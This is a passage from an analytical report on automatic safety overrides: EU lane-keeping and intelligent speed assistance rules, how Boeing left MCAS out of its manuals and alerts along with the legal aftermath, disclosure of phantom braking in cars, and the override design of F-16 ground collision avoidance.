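*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets separate rules for lane keeping. The system looks for lane markings and need not work where there are none. Between 65 and 130 km/h, it must warn the driver by the time a tyre is 30 centimetres past the inner edge of a marking. From 70 km/h, it must also keep the tyre from going any further, by steering or by braking individual wheels.

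The steering requirement covers only gentle drifts, in which the car moves sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 meters per second. At the test speed of 72 km/h, a car drifting at the top of that range heads toward the line at an angle of about 1.4 degrees. It goes from touching the line to 30 centimeters past it in 0.6 seconds, which leaves little time for a warning to work by itself.

The system must warn at both solid and dashed lines but is required to steer the car back only at solid ones. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and current technology has difficulty detecting whether a crossing is intentional. The Commission reasoned that unnecessary steering might prompt drivers to switch the system off, so it accepted more missed activations at dashed lines in exchange for fewer false ones.

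Some drivers also cross a solid line on purpose, so the car needs evidence of intent. The regulation lets the car suppress its warning after any "driver action which indicates an intention to depart from the lane". Using the turn signal is the obvious example, though the regulation doesn't name it. Manufacturers must document which driver actions the system detects and how it uses them to suppress the warning.

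An examiner then checks this documentation to confirm that an unintentional drift won't suppress the system. None of the prescribed driving tests covers the opposite error, in which the system steers against a driver who meant to cross the line. If a driver on a country road moves over a solid line to give a cyclist room but doesn't signal, a system that doesn't detect that the move is intentional would steer back toward the cyclist. The regulation requires designs to minimize such interventions but sets no maximum rate. The American standard for emergency braking has a similar imbalance.

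The force a driver needs to override the correction may not exceed 50 newtons, or about 11 pounds. Near the end of Lion Air flight 610, the first officer was pulling about nine times as hard. The steering assistance also must not cut out suddenly once the driver overrides it, since a driver still pushing hard might then swerve. For systems that brake individual wheels instead of steering, the driver must not have to turn the steering wheel more than 25 degrees to override the correction.

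The car must show a light during every correction. If a correction lasts more than ten seconds, the car must also sound a warning. If the driver hasn't been steering, the warning must also sound from the second correction within three minutes, and it gets longer from the third. These rules seem aimed at drivers who let the system steer for them.

Switching off lane keeping takes at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing a button and holding it. Muting the warning sound must be easy and must leave the steering correction on. This is a good design because a driver who only dislikes the noise can silence it without losing the protection. The whole system turns back on each time the car starts.

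Australia has since proposed turning these rules into a UN regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane-Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2024) lists a later version of the proposal as adopted.

### How often cars get the limit wrong

If the speed limit changes every five kilometers and a car always updates 500 meters late, it has the right limit for 90% of the distance but is wrong at every change.

Thatcham Research, a British automotive research center, measured accuracy both ways. Its testers drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles in total and recorded whether each displayed the correct limit whenever it changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives these results:

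| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong at about 26% of speed limit changes but over only 9% of the distance, so its average error lasted at most about a third of the usual distance between changes. Either the car corrected itself before the next change or its errors were mostly on short stretches of road. A driver who passes ten changes on a journey would still see two or three wrong limits in the MG and about one in the BMW.

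Three cars can't represent the whole market, and Thatcham tested them on British roads, where the EU's accuracy requirement doesn't apply. The cars might do better on the roads for which manufacturers have to prove accuracy. Still, the gap between the two measures is large in all three cars, so it is unlikely to come from one bad design.

These figures also don't measure how often drivers get false warnings, because a wrong limit causes one only if it is too low and the driver is above it. If the limit is too high, the car may fail to warn a driver who is speeding. The size of the error matters too. The Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors.

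The testers also saw readings for limits that don't exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Salisbury (2026), in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, quotes Yousif Al-Ani, a Thatcham engineer, as saying that systems should filter out such readings. This plausibility check would be simple, and manufacturers have little excuse for omitting it when cruise control can respond to the reading. But it can't detect the error when the camera reads a real 30 mph sign on a side road and applies it to the main road.

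Al-Ani suggests that cars should have to be right at 90% or more of speed limit changes, which only the BMW achieved. Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars, and its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024) awards points for accuracy above 80% by distance and the same number for accuracy above 80% at changes. On Thatcham's figures, the Tesla would have earned both sets of points and the MG only the first. Car buyers look at these ratings, so the ratings may improve accuracy sooner than a change in the law would.

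### Do drivers leave the systems on?

Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like these are why people turn ISA off, but gave no figure for how many do. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research organization, thinks many motorists will instead tire of switching it off, according to Highways News. Resetting ISA at each start relies on drivers tiring in this way, but Gooding's remark is only a prediction.

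Much better evidence should exist, because the delegated regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of time or distance their customers drive with ISA on and off, and the share they drive above the detected limit. They must give the on and off figures separately for sounds, vibrating pedals, pedals that push back, and speed control. National authorities were to send the totals to the Commission from July 2024, at least every six months for two years. The Commission does not appear to have published them.

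Estimates of ISA's benefit depend heavily on these figures. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a safety group in Brussels, says that systems that cut engine power at the limit could reduce road deaths by 20%, according to RAC's *Mandatory speed limiters set for UK cars ‘can be overridden’*. That would be about 4,000 fewer deaths a year, based on the EU's 19,900 in 2024. But a reduction that large would require nearly every vehicle on the road to have such a system and most drivers to leave it on and obey it. Most vehicles on the road are older than the mandate, and new ones may only beep instead of cutting engine power.

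The share of drivers who leave ISA on could overstate its benefit, even when that share is high, because those who switch it off are probably the ones who speed most. Suppose that 10% of drivers cause half of the deaths that ISA could prevent, and that half of those drivers switch it off while everyone else leaves it on. ISA would then be on for 95% of drivers but would prevent a quarter fewer deaths than if everyone left it on.

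Crash records could help settle this. The General Safety Regulation also requires an event data recorder, which stores the state of the car's safety systems just before and during a collision. Researchers could compare how often ISA was off in serious crashes with how often it is off in ordinary driving.

### The dispute over stronger intervention

ETSC wanted the EU to require systems that cut engine power. After pressure from the industry, the EU also allowed the light-and-sound option. The RAC reports that ETSC objected that drivers find sounds annoying and are more likely to switch them off. When the rules came out, ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) called on manufacturers to go beyond the minimum.

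The argument resumed in July 2026. Petrík (2026) wrote in the Slovak news report *Pípanie bola len predohra* that the Commission was considering a new generation of ISA that could reduce engine power. Jacobs adds in *EU wants to introduce system that automatically slows speeding cars* that the system would combine satellite navigation, digital maps, 5G signals and cameras, and could arrive in 2030. Drivers could still go faster briefly in an emergency. The Commission says the plans are only exploratory.

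The main difference from today's speed control is that the reported system would be compulsory. Manufacturers can already install speed control that the driver can override by pressing the accelerator. If the reported system allowed an override only in emergencies, the EU would probably have to amend the General Safety Regulation, which protects the driver's ability to exceed the detected limit.

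Jacobs reports that critics worry about missed signs, outdated maps and inaccurate satellite positions, and warn that unexpected slowing could endanger traffic. Caradisiac's *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) calls the measure particularly dangerous. Other objections concern hacking, privacy and lost revenue from speeding fines. Lost revenue is a poor reason to oppose a safety system, since fines exist to discourage speeding.

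A beep that drivers switch off or ignore doesn't improve safety, and ETSC is right that stronger feedback could do more. But Thatcham's results suggest that some current cars don't read speed limits accurately enough to slow down automatically, even with an easy override. Before cars slow automatically, a regulator could require high accuracy where the limit changes and a filter for impossible readings. Until then, an accelerator that pushes back may be the best compromise, because it is harder to ignore than a beep and the car doesn't slow unless the driver eases off.

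Public acceptance may be less of an obstacle than the debate suggests. *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (IIHS, 2026) cites a 2025 IIHS survey of American drivers in which more than 60% said they would accept warnings and about half said they would accept a system that slowed the car. But few American drivers are likely to have used one that slows the car, and agreeing to it in a survey is easier than putting up with its mistakes every day.

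The Commission has to report on the General Safety Regulation by 7 July 2027 and every five years after that. The first report must evaluate ISA's accuracy and error rate in real driving, and the Commission may propose new legislation with it. ETSC (2026), a response to the Commission's review of road safety policy, also asks for an EU road safety agency to investigate collisions and near-misses involving driver assistance and publish the findings.

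A separate proposal, the Automotive Omnibus, would freeze safety requirements for small cars for ten years. ETSC (2026) argues that this could keep the EU from requiring the next generation of ISA and emergency braking in those cars. A freeze could also block stricter accuracy tests, so owners of small cars would keep getting false warnings that a better standard might have prevented.

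## Telling operators what the machine does

Manuals and training can explain an automatic override in advance, so the operator learns which control stops the machine. A light, sound or message can signal when the override is acting, so the operator knows when to use that control. Afterwards, a log can show what the override did, which helps mechanics find the fault and helps the operator prove there was one.

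Boeing's pilot manuals for the first 737 MAX aircraft left out MCAS, no light showed when it was acting, and the message that would have pointed mechanics to a faulty sensor didn't work on most of the aircraft.

### Why the manuals left out MCAS

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It is very critical of Boeing, but it relies heavily on company emails and minutes, so readers can judge much of the evidence for themselves.

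Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training for a new version of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Level A can mean reading highlighted pages, with no test. Level B uses lectures or computer lessons and includes a test, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for no more than Level B. On 4 May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed the goal of keeping training to 16 hours or less of Level B as one of the program's open risks. One of his concerns was a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

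Later that month a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. In the company's tracking database, someone suggested dropping the name because "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changed manuals and training. According to the minutes, which an employee emailed on 7 June, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which 737 pilots already knew. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

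The description was accurate, because MCAS is part of the Speed Trim System, but it hid the difference that mattered most to a pilot in trouble. Pulling back on the control column stops ordinary speed trim from pushing the nose down, but it does not stop MCAS.

At about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, Teal and the MAX program's general manager approved the redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A little over three hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only "WAY outside" normal flight. The FAA official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed to the removal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could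 not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign.

The redesign undercut Forkner's argument. Before the redesign, MCAS could act only at higher speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft, which rises in a tight turn) exceeded certain limits. A false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have triggered it during an ordinary climb. Afterward, a false reading was enough, as happened on both flights that crashed. Pilots mainly needed to know about false activations, because only those required them to do something. Correct activations would be rare and would only make the column heavier.

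In October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress why the company had left MCAS out of the manuals. He said Boeing intended to give pilots what they need to fly the airplane rather than educate them on system details, and to avoid adding "more information than what is useful for the pilots". In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told the FAA that its rationale for the omission remained valid. By the October hearing it had changed its position, and John Hamilton, chief engineer of its commercial airplanes division, said the company now understood that pilots want more information.

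Muilenburg's explanation may be sincere, since people can believe that a detail is useless to pilots and also be glad to save money by omitting it. But the committee found that his account did not fit the 2013 records, where cost, certification and training all appear. The committee left open whether Boeing had intended to deceive anyone or had shown poor judgment.

At least one airline heard about MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides on what MCAS was for and when it would act. The information did not reach Southwest's pilots, and it would soon have misled them if it had. One slide described a "small amount of trim wheel movement", but Boeing later quadrupled the largest MCAS command.

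### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal the system's existence from regulators, but disputes how much else Boeing told them.

The international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification found that Boeing's documents would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of MCAS's inputs or the limits of its authority. The little information the agency had went to separate groups within it, so nobody could easily put it together. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, but none specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower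 the elevator. This is plausible, although the danger was much easier to see after two accidents.

Boeing also never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session and had found the result "catastrophic". No rule specifically required the company to share this.

Some of the people responsible for MCAS did not understand it. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the design, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In June 2016 a Boeing employee who advised on certification asked a colleague what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. The colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A manual page based on that answer would have reassured pilots about the failure that caused both accidents. So besides restoring the deleted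 references, somebody would have had to check that the description was true.

### The light that Boeing dropped

A Boeing design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up of a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. Hamilton told Congress that Boeing deleted the light because an existing one, SPEED TRIM FAIL, could do the same job.

The MCAS light would probably have stayed off throughout flight 610, because its purpose was to warn that MCAS had failed to activate, and on that flight MCAS activated repeatedly when it should not have, in response to its sensor reading. The light's main benefit would have been indirect, since a light marked MCAS on the panel would have prompted every pilot to ask what MCAS was.

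Boeing's staff were still debating the question in May 2014. In notes from a meeting that month, they recorded that an MCAS failure would count as minor if a light indicated it and major if none did. They also asked whether a light was necessary: "after all, what would the crew do?"

A good test of whether an alert is worth having is whether the crew has to act on it. If MCAS stops working, the crew has nothing to do, because the aircraft is safe without it. But if MCAS is trimming the nose down because of a false reading, the crew has to trim it back up and cut power to the trim motor. By this test, Boeing could reasonably drop a light showing that MCAS had stopped working, but it needed some way to tell pilots that MCAS was acting on a false reading.

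A light that came on whenever MCAS was acting would have helped more. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight, who survived the same fault, thought the Speed Trim System was running in the wrong direction. With such a light, he could have told the mechanics that MCAS was acting.

### An alert that needed an optional gauge

The AOA DISAGREE message is meant to appear when readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made it standard on the previous generation of the 737 in 2006, after a customer asked for it. On the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge showing the angle of attack, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft had one.

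The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces the fault through Boeing's exchanges with Rockwell Collins, the supplier that wrote the software:

1. In January 2014 a joint review produced a Boeing requirement that tied the message to the gauge.
2. Collins asked for clarification, and in November 2014 Boeing decided that the message should not depend on the gauge. Collins delivered software that worked this way.
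3. In May 2015 Boeing reported a different problem. The message could appear when one sensor had no valid reading, which made the comparison meaningless.
4. In July 2015 Collins fixed this by having the software check that the gauge was on display before it showed the message. On an aircraft without a gauge, the message could therefore never appear.

Boeing retested the software, found that the problem from May was gone, and accepted the fix. During the retest, the company evidently did not check whether the message still worked on an aircraft without the gauge.

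Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. After an internal review, it decided that the mistake did not affect safety and that the repair could wait until 2020. In October an employee argued that pilots should get a bulletin about "what they may be missing", but a colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it, and Hamilton later told Congress that he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working message.

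Boeing argues that the message gives supplementary information and requires no specific action by the crew. The FAA also concluded that the missing message was not unsafe, but added that any feature in an approved design has to work. Boeing's argument leaves out the mechanics, who would probably have tested the sensor if the message had appeared on the flight before the Lion Air crash.

It also overlooks what Boeing was telling pilots in the meantime. The manual Boeing issued to Lion Air in August 2018, a year after discovering the fault, still described the alert as working. This could mislead pilots more than leaving the alert out of the manual, because pilots who believe the alert works will take its absence as evidence that the sensors agree, and so could overlook the real cause.

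After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018 that listed the message as a possible sign of a bad sensor, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's order the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing named the system in a notice to airlines on 10 November, twelve days after the crash, once operators had asked for more information.

### The criminal cases

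In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement that deferred the prosecution, as part of a settlement worth $2.5 billion.

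Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. A grand jury indicted him on charges of deceiving the FAA group that evaluates aircraft for pilot training, but a trial jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that the jurors took less than two hours to clear him of four counts of wire fraud. The defense argued that Boeing's engineers had changed MCAS without his knowledge and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. One juror saw the case more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", the aviation magazine Flying reported.

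The case against the company lasted much longer. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the main steps:

- **May 2024.** The department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud.
- **July 2024.** Boeing and the department submitted a proposed plea agreement, which the court rejected in December.
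- **May 2025.** The two sides signed an agreement under which the department would not prosecute.
- **November 2025.** The court dismissed the charge at the department's request.

Under the 2025 deal, Boeing had to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). Victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. It held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The government can still refile the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

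Forkner's acquittal is compatible with Boeing's admission because the jury had to decide only whether prosecutors had proved the case against him, which the company's admission could not settle. No jury heard the case against Boeing. The appeals court wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes, a much narrower explanation than the investigators' findings about the sensor, the design and the safety assessment.

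Fraud law is also a poor way to make sure operators get good information. An employee who unknowingly passes on an outdated description has not committed fraud, but the pilots who rely on it are as badly informed as if the employee had lied.

### New alerts, procedures and training

The FAA required better information for pilots, both before and during flight, as a condition of the MAX's return to service. The AOA DISAGREE message now works whether or not the aircraft has the angle-of-attack gauge. American airline pilots had to complete special training on the ground and in flight, including training on MCAS, before they could fly the MAX again. Crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had tried out the proposed training in London.

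The FAA also describes eight new or revised procedures:

| Procedure | Main change |
|---|---|
| Runaway Stabilizer | Covers movement that is continuous or wrong for the flight conditions, and adds steps to memorize for controlling pitch and speed |
| Stabilizer Trim Inoperative | Notes that slowing down makes the hand wheel easier to use |
| Airspeed Unreliable | Adds a way to find a reliable airspeed reading without looking up tables |
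| AOA DISAGREE | Sends the crew straight to Airspeed Unreliable |
| IAS DISAGREE | Unchanged, but now part of the official flight manual |
| ALT DISAGREE | Sends the crew to Airspeed Unreliable if the airspeeds also disagree |
| SPEED TRIM FAIL | States that speed trim will not work for the rest of the flight |
| STAB OUT OF TRIM | Tells the crew not to take off if the alert is on |

The change to the first procedure is probably the most useful, because the new wording also covers trim that keeps stopping and starting, as it did under MCAS. The revised procedures also leave fewer separate problems for a crew to solve. A bad angle-of-attack sensor can still set off several messages at once, but most of them now lead to the same checklist.

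The redesign did less to show pilots when MCAS is acting. The FAA says a normal activation looks the same in the cockpit as before, so pilots still have to notice it from the movement of the trim wheel and the feel of the column. This matters less than it did because a false activation is much less likely and pilots can now counter it with the column alone.

### Between 5.5 and 10 degrees

The new monitor that compares the two sensors turns MCAS off when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, but AOA DISAGREE does not appear until they differ by more than 10. With the flaps up, the pilots see the following:

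| Difference between the sensors | MCAS | What the pilots see |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 degrees | On | No alert from either check |
| Over 5.5 and up to 10 degrees | Off for the rest of the flight | Master Caution, FLT CONT and SPEED TRIM FAIL lights |
| Over 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds | Off for the rest of the flight | The same three lights and the AOA DISAGREE message |

Suppose one sensor reads 7 degrees too high. The Master Caution light alerts the crew, FLT CONT (flight controls) shows which group of systems to check, and SPEED TRIM FAIL on the overhead panel identifies the lost function. Pressing the Master Caution button clears the first two lights. The third stays on until the end of the flight, and the crew has no action to take.

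The pilots know that speed trim has failed, and with the new training they should know that MCAS is unavailable too. But they don't know why, because SPEED TRIM FAIL can also come on when MCAS reaches its cumulative limit or when one of the flight control computers is faulty. The stick shaker on the side with the bad sensor could also give a stall warning too early, and no message would suggest that the sensor was the cause.

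This gap is a weakness but probably not a dangerous one. MCAS is off, and a smaller sensor error distorts the airspeed and altitude readings less. On flight 610, an error of 21 degrees made the two airspeed readings differ by about 15 knots. If the effect is roughly proportional, an error of 7 degrees would make them differ by about 5 knots. The aircraft also records a maintenance item, so mechanics can look for the cause after landing even if the pilots never suspect the sensor.

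Lowering the message's threshold to 5.5 degrees would close the gap, but it would also send crews to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist when their airspeed was nearly right. A better solution might be a message that appears only after landing and shows mechanics which check failed.

Pilots get even less notice when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor. MCAS then continues on the other sensor, and the SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on only when the crew checks for stored faults before landing, so for most of the flight the pilots do not know that MCAS can no longer compare the two sensors. As with the dropped MCAS light, there would be no action for them to take if they knew.

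### Warnings to car drivers

Carmakers disclose automatic braking in advance mainly through the owner's manual. This is weaker than Level A on the FAA's scale, which at least requires pilots to go through the training material. The FAA uses Level A for differences that have little effect on how pilots operate a system, and the possibility that a car will brake hard on a highway for no reason is more serious than that.

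A manual can usefully explain how to override the brakes or what blocks the camera. A general warning that the system may brake unnecessarily is much less useful, because it doesn't tell drivers when to expect this or what to do. It may help the manufacturer more than the driver, because it gives dealers grounds for calling the braking normal. Honda owners told NHTSA that their dealers had called it normal. If sudden braking on an empty road counts as normal, drivers can't use the manual to tell whether their car is faulty.

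Disclosure at the moment of braking has a different limit, because the driver has little time to read. A car that brakes hard loses about 36 mph in the two seconds a driver might spend reading a dashboard message. A sound or simple symbol can signal at once that the car is braking by itself, but an explanation is mostly useful afterwards. If the screen then showed "braked for stationary vehicle ahead" on an empty road, the driver would know that the emergency braking system had detected a vehicle that wasn't there, and that the brakes themselves had not failed. Some of the French drivers who reported phantom braking could not tell whether the system had made a mistake or the brakes had failed.

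### Getting the data after a false activation

French drivers have a further problem, which the member of parliament Romain Daubié raised in his written question of July 2025. To prove that a car is defective, an owner needs an independent technical report, which requires an examination that either both sides agree to or a court orders. Manufacturers rarely agree to one. According to Daubié, owners, their insurers and independent mechanics cannot read the data directly, because the manufacturer usually makes it readable only with its own tools. The owner therefore needs either the manufacturer's help or a lawsuit.

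The prosecutor refused to have the car from the A40 motorway crash examined, which shows how difficult this can be. That car had stopped on the motorway and caused a collision, so a driver who was only frightened has little chance of getting an official examination that way.

The event data recorder that European law requires covers only the moments around a collision, so it misses most false activations, which do not end in a collision. A useful log would record every automatic intervention, along with the time, the speed, which system acted, what it had detected, and the driver's pedal and steering inputs.

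Even this log would prove only part of the owner's case. An entry such as "stationary object, 40 meters" would show what the software detected, but not whether the object was there. To establish that, the owner would also need the camera image from that moment or a dashboard camera recording.

Manufacturers can fairly object that detailed logs could reveal how their software works and expose drivers' movements to insurers or the police. But a short record of each intervention would reveal little about the software, and the car could release it only with the owner's consent. The record would also help manufacturers when the braking was justified, since it could show a real vehicle that the driver had not noticed.

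Another member of parliament, Rolland (2025, *ADAS*), asked the government in December 2025 whether it would seek European rules on the liability of manufacturers and repairers when driver assistance fails, and whether France would publish an annual report on such incidents. A report based on the cars' own logs would be far more informative than one based on drivers' complaints, which would have the same weaknesses as other complaint counts. European rules already require manufacturers to report how often drivers switch off intelligent speed assistance, so a similar duty to report automatic braking seems feasible.

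### Can operators have too much information?

Muilenburg's argument against telling pilots more than they can use has support. Billings made the same point about cockpits long before the MAX. The crew of flight 610 had to deal with a stick shaker, several messages and repeated radio calls while MCAS was pushing the nose down, and one more alert could have made this worse.

But the argument is much stronger for alerts than for manuals. Pilots have to deal with an alert during an emergency, while they can read a manual when nothing else is happening. Boeing described MCAS to Southwest in only two slides out of 75 pages, so the extra reading would have taken a few minutes. The simulator training that Boeing wanted to avoid would have taken far more time and money, but it wouldn't have taken pilots' attention during a flight.

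The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how much work they create. A working AOA DISAGREE message would have given the Lion Air crew one more alert to read, but it could have explained most of the other alerts.

The accidents are mixed evidence on how much advance information helps. The crew of Lion Air flight 043 had never heard of MCAS but survived the fault. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing's bulletin and knew part of the procedure. The first officer called for the right switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

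The bulletin and the FAA's order left out or underplayed the facts that the Ethiopian crew needed most, so the case does not show that information is useless. A pilot who knew those facts could also have extended the flaps, or held the trim switch until the column felt light before cutting off the trim motor.

A sensible rule is to tell operators anything that would change what they do when the machine goes wrong. Pilots therefore needed to know that pulling the column back would not stop MCAS, but Boeing could have left the system's exact speed thresholds out of the manual without doing any harm.

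## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands control back to the pilot. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since 2014. It overrides the pilot more abruptly than MCAS did. Pilots disliked the idea at first but have largely come to accept it.

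The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or can't respond to it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the student was still unconscious. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

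### The last possible recovery

Auto-GCAS works in five steps, which Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) set out in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It works out the profile of the ground ahead from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
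5. If a collision is imminent, the autopilot recovers the aircraft at the last second and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

The system can wait as long as a recovery started now would clear the ground by a safety margin. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of a flight in the 1998 prototype, explains that the computer simulated the F-16 in real time, allowing for the fuel burned so far, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's delays.

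In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, at about 180 degrees per second in the prototype, and then pulls up at 5 g.

A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. If the wings are already level and the speed *V* stays constant, an aircraft diving at angle *γ* that pulls up at *n* g loses roughly

*V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

before it levels out. At 400 knots over flat ground, a 5 g pull-up gives these figures:

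| Dive angle | Height the pull-up takes | Height lost in 1.5 seconds before it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 50 ft | 180 ft | 230 ft |
| 30 degrees | 470 ft | 510 ft | 980 ft |
| 60 degrees | 1,770 ft | 880 ft | 2,650 ft |

No fixed height would work as a trigger. A system that acted at 1,000 feet would intervene more than six seconds too soon in the shallow dive and too late in the steep one.

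### Three requirements in order of priority

The developers gave Auto-GCAS three requirements, ranked in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. When two conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence.

**Do no harm** means that the system does nothing if it can't be sure of helping. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes work on an open-source version, gives the example of orientation sensors that may be wrong. The system then turns itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. The original MCAS had no such safeguard against a false angle-of-attack reading. The 1998 ground collision avoidance prototype also went on standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear or opened the refueling door, since a sudden pull-up near a runway or a tanker could cause a crash.

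The **do not impede** rule is why the system waits until the last second, since fighter pilots fly low on purpose. The prototype's test pilot flew through desert mountains about 200 feet above the ground, at more than 500 knots, without an unwanted activation.

**Avoid collisions** comes last because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it then protects nobody. The developers designed it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. A more sensitive version that could prevent all of them would save fewer aircraft if false activations led pilots to turn it off on just 3% of the flights that needed it.

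This last requirement still meant that the system had to act, not only warn. According to Niedober and colleagues, a Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found that ground warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes in fighters. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may turn the wrong way.

### How early is too early?

Earlier developers had defined a nuisance by the aircraft's height above the ground. The Auto-GCAS team used time instead and based its standard on pilots' behavior. Test pilots flew toward terrain in a range of conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

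The team compared these moments with the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. It found that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before that point. An earlier recovery would interrupt a pilot who might still have been about to act.

Those 1.5 seconds must also cover any error in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery. In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 510 feet in that time, but in the 10-degree dive it descends only 180. Accurate maps therefore matter most in shallow dives, where a small error in the mapped ground height uses up most of the margin.

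The recovery also has to be aggressive. A 3 g pull-up from the 30-degree dive would take about twice as much height as a 5 g one, so it would have to start 1.4 seconds earlier, nearly the whole allowance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) adds that pilots may see a weak recovery as unnecessary because they could have pulled up harder themselves. Letting the system pull up harder therefore reduces false activations, whereas letting a car brake harder automatically also puts the traffic behind at greater risk.

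### Stopping the recovery

Pilots wanted the final say, so the prototype at first let them override the recovery at any time by moving the stick. The developers changed their minds after tests showed that a 0.3-second input in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. A disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way.

The developers then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but still let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot could also stop the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This combines hard and soft protection, since the pilot can't override the recovery's steering but can easily cancel the recovery.

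Pushing on the stick is a sensible way to override the system because a pilot whose aircraft suddenly pulls up for no reason will probably push anyway. It also takes less than a fifth of the 103 pounds of force that the first officer of Lion Air flight 610 used to pull back, which did not stop the descent.

The prototype also told the pilot what it was doing:

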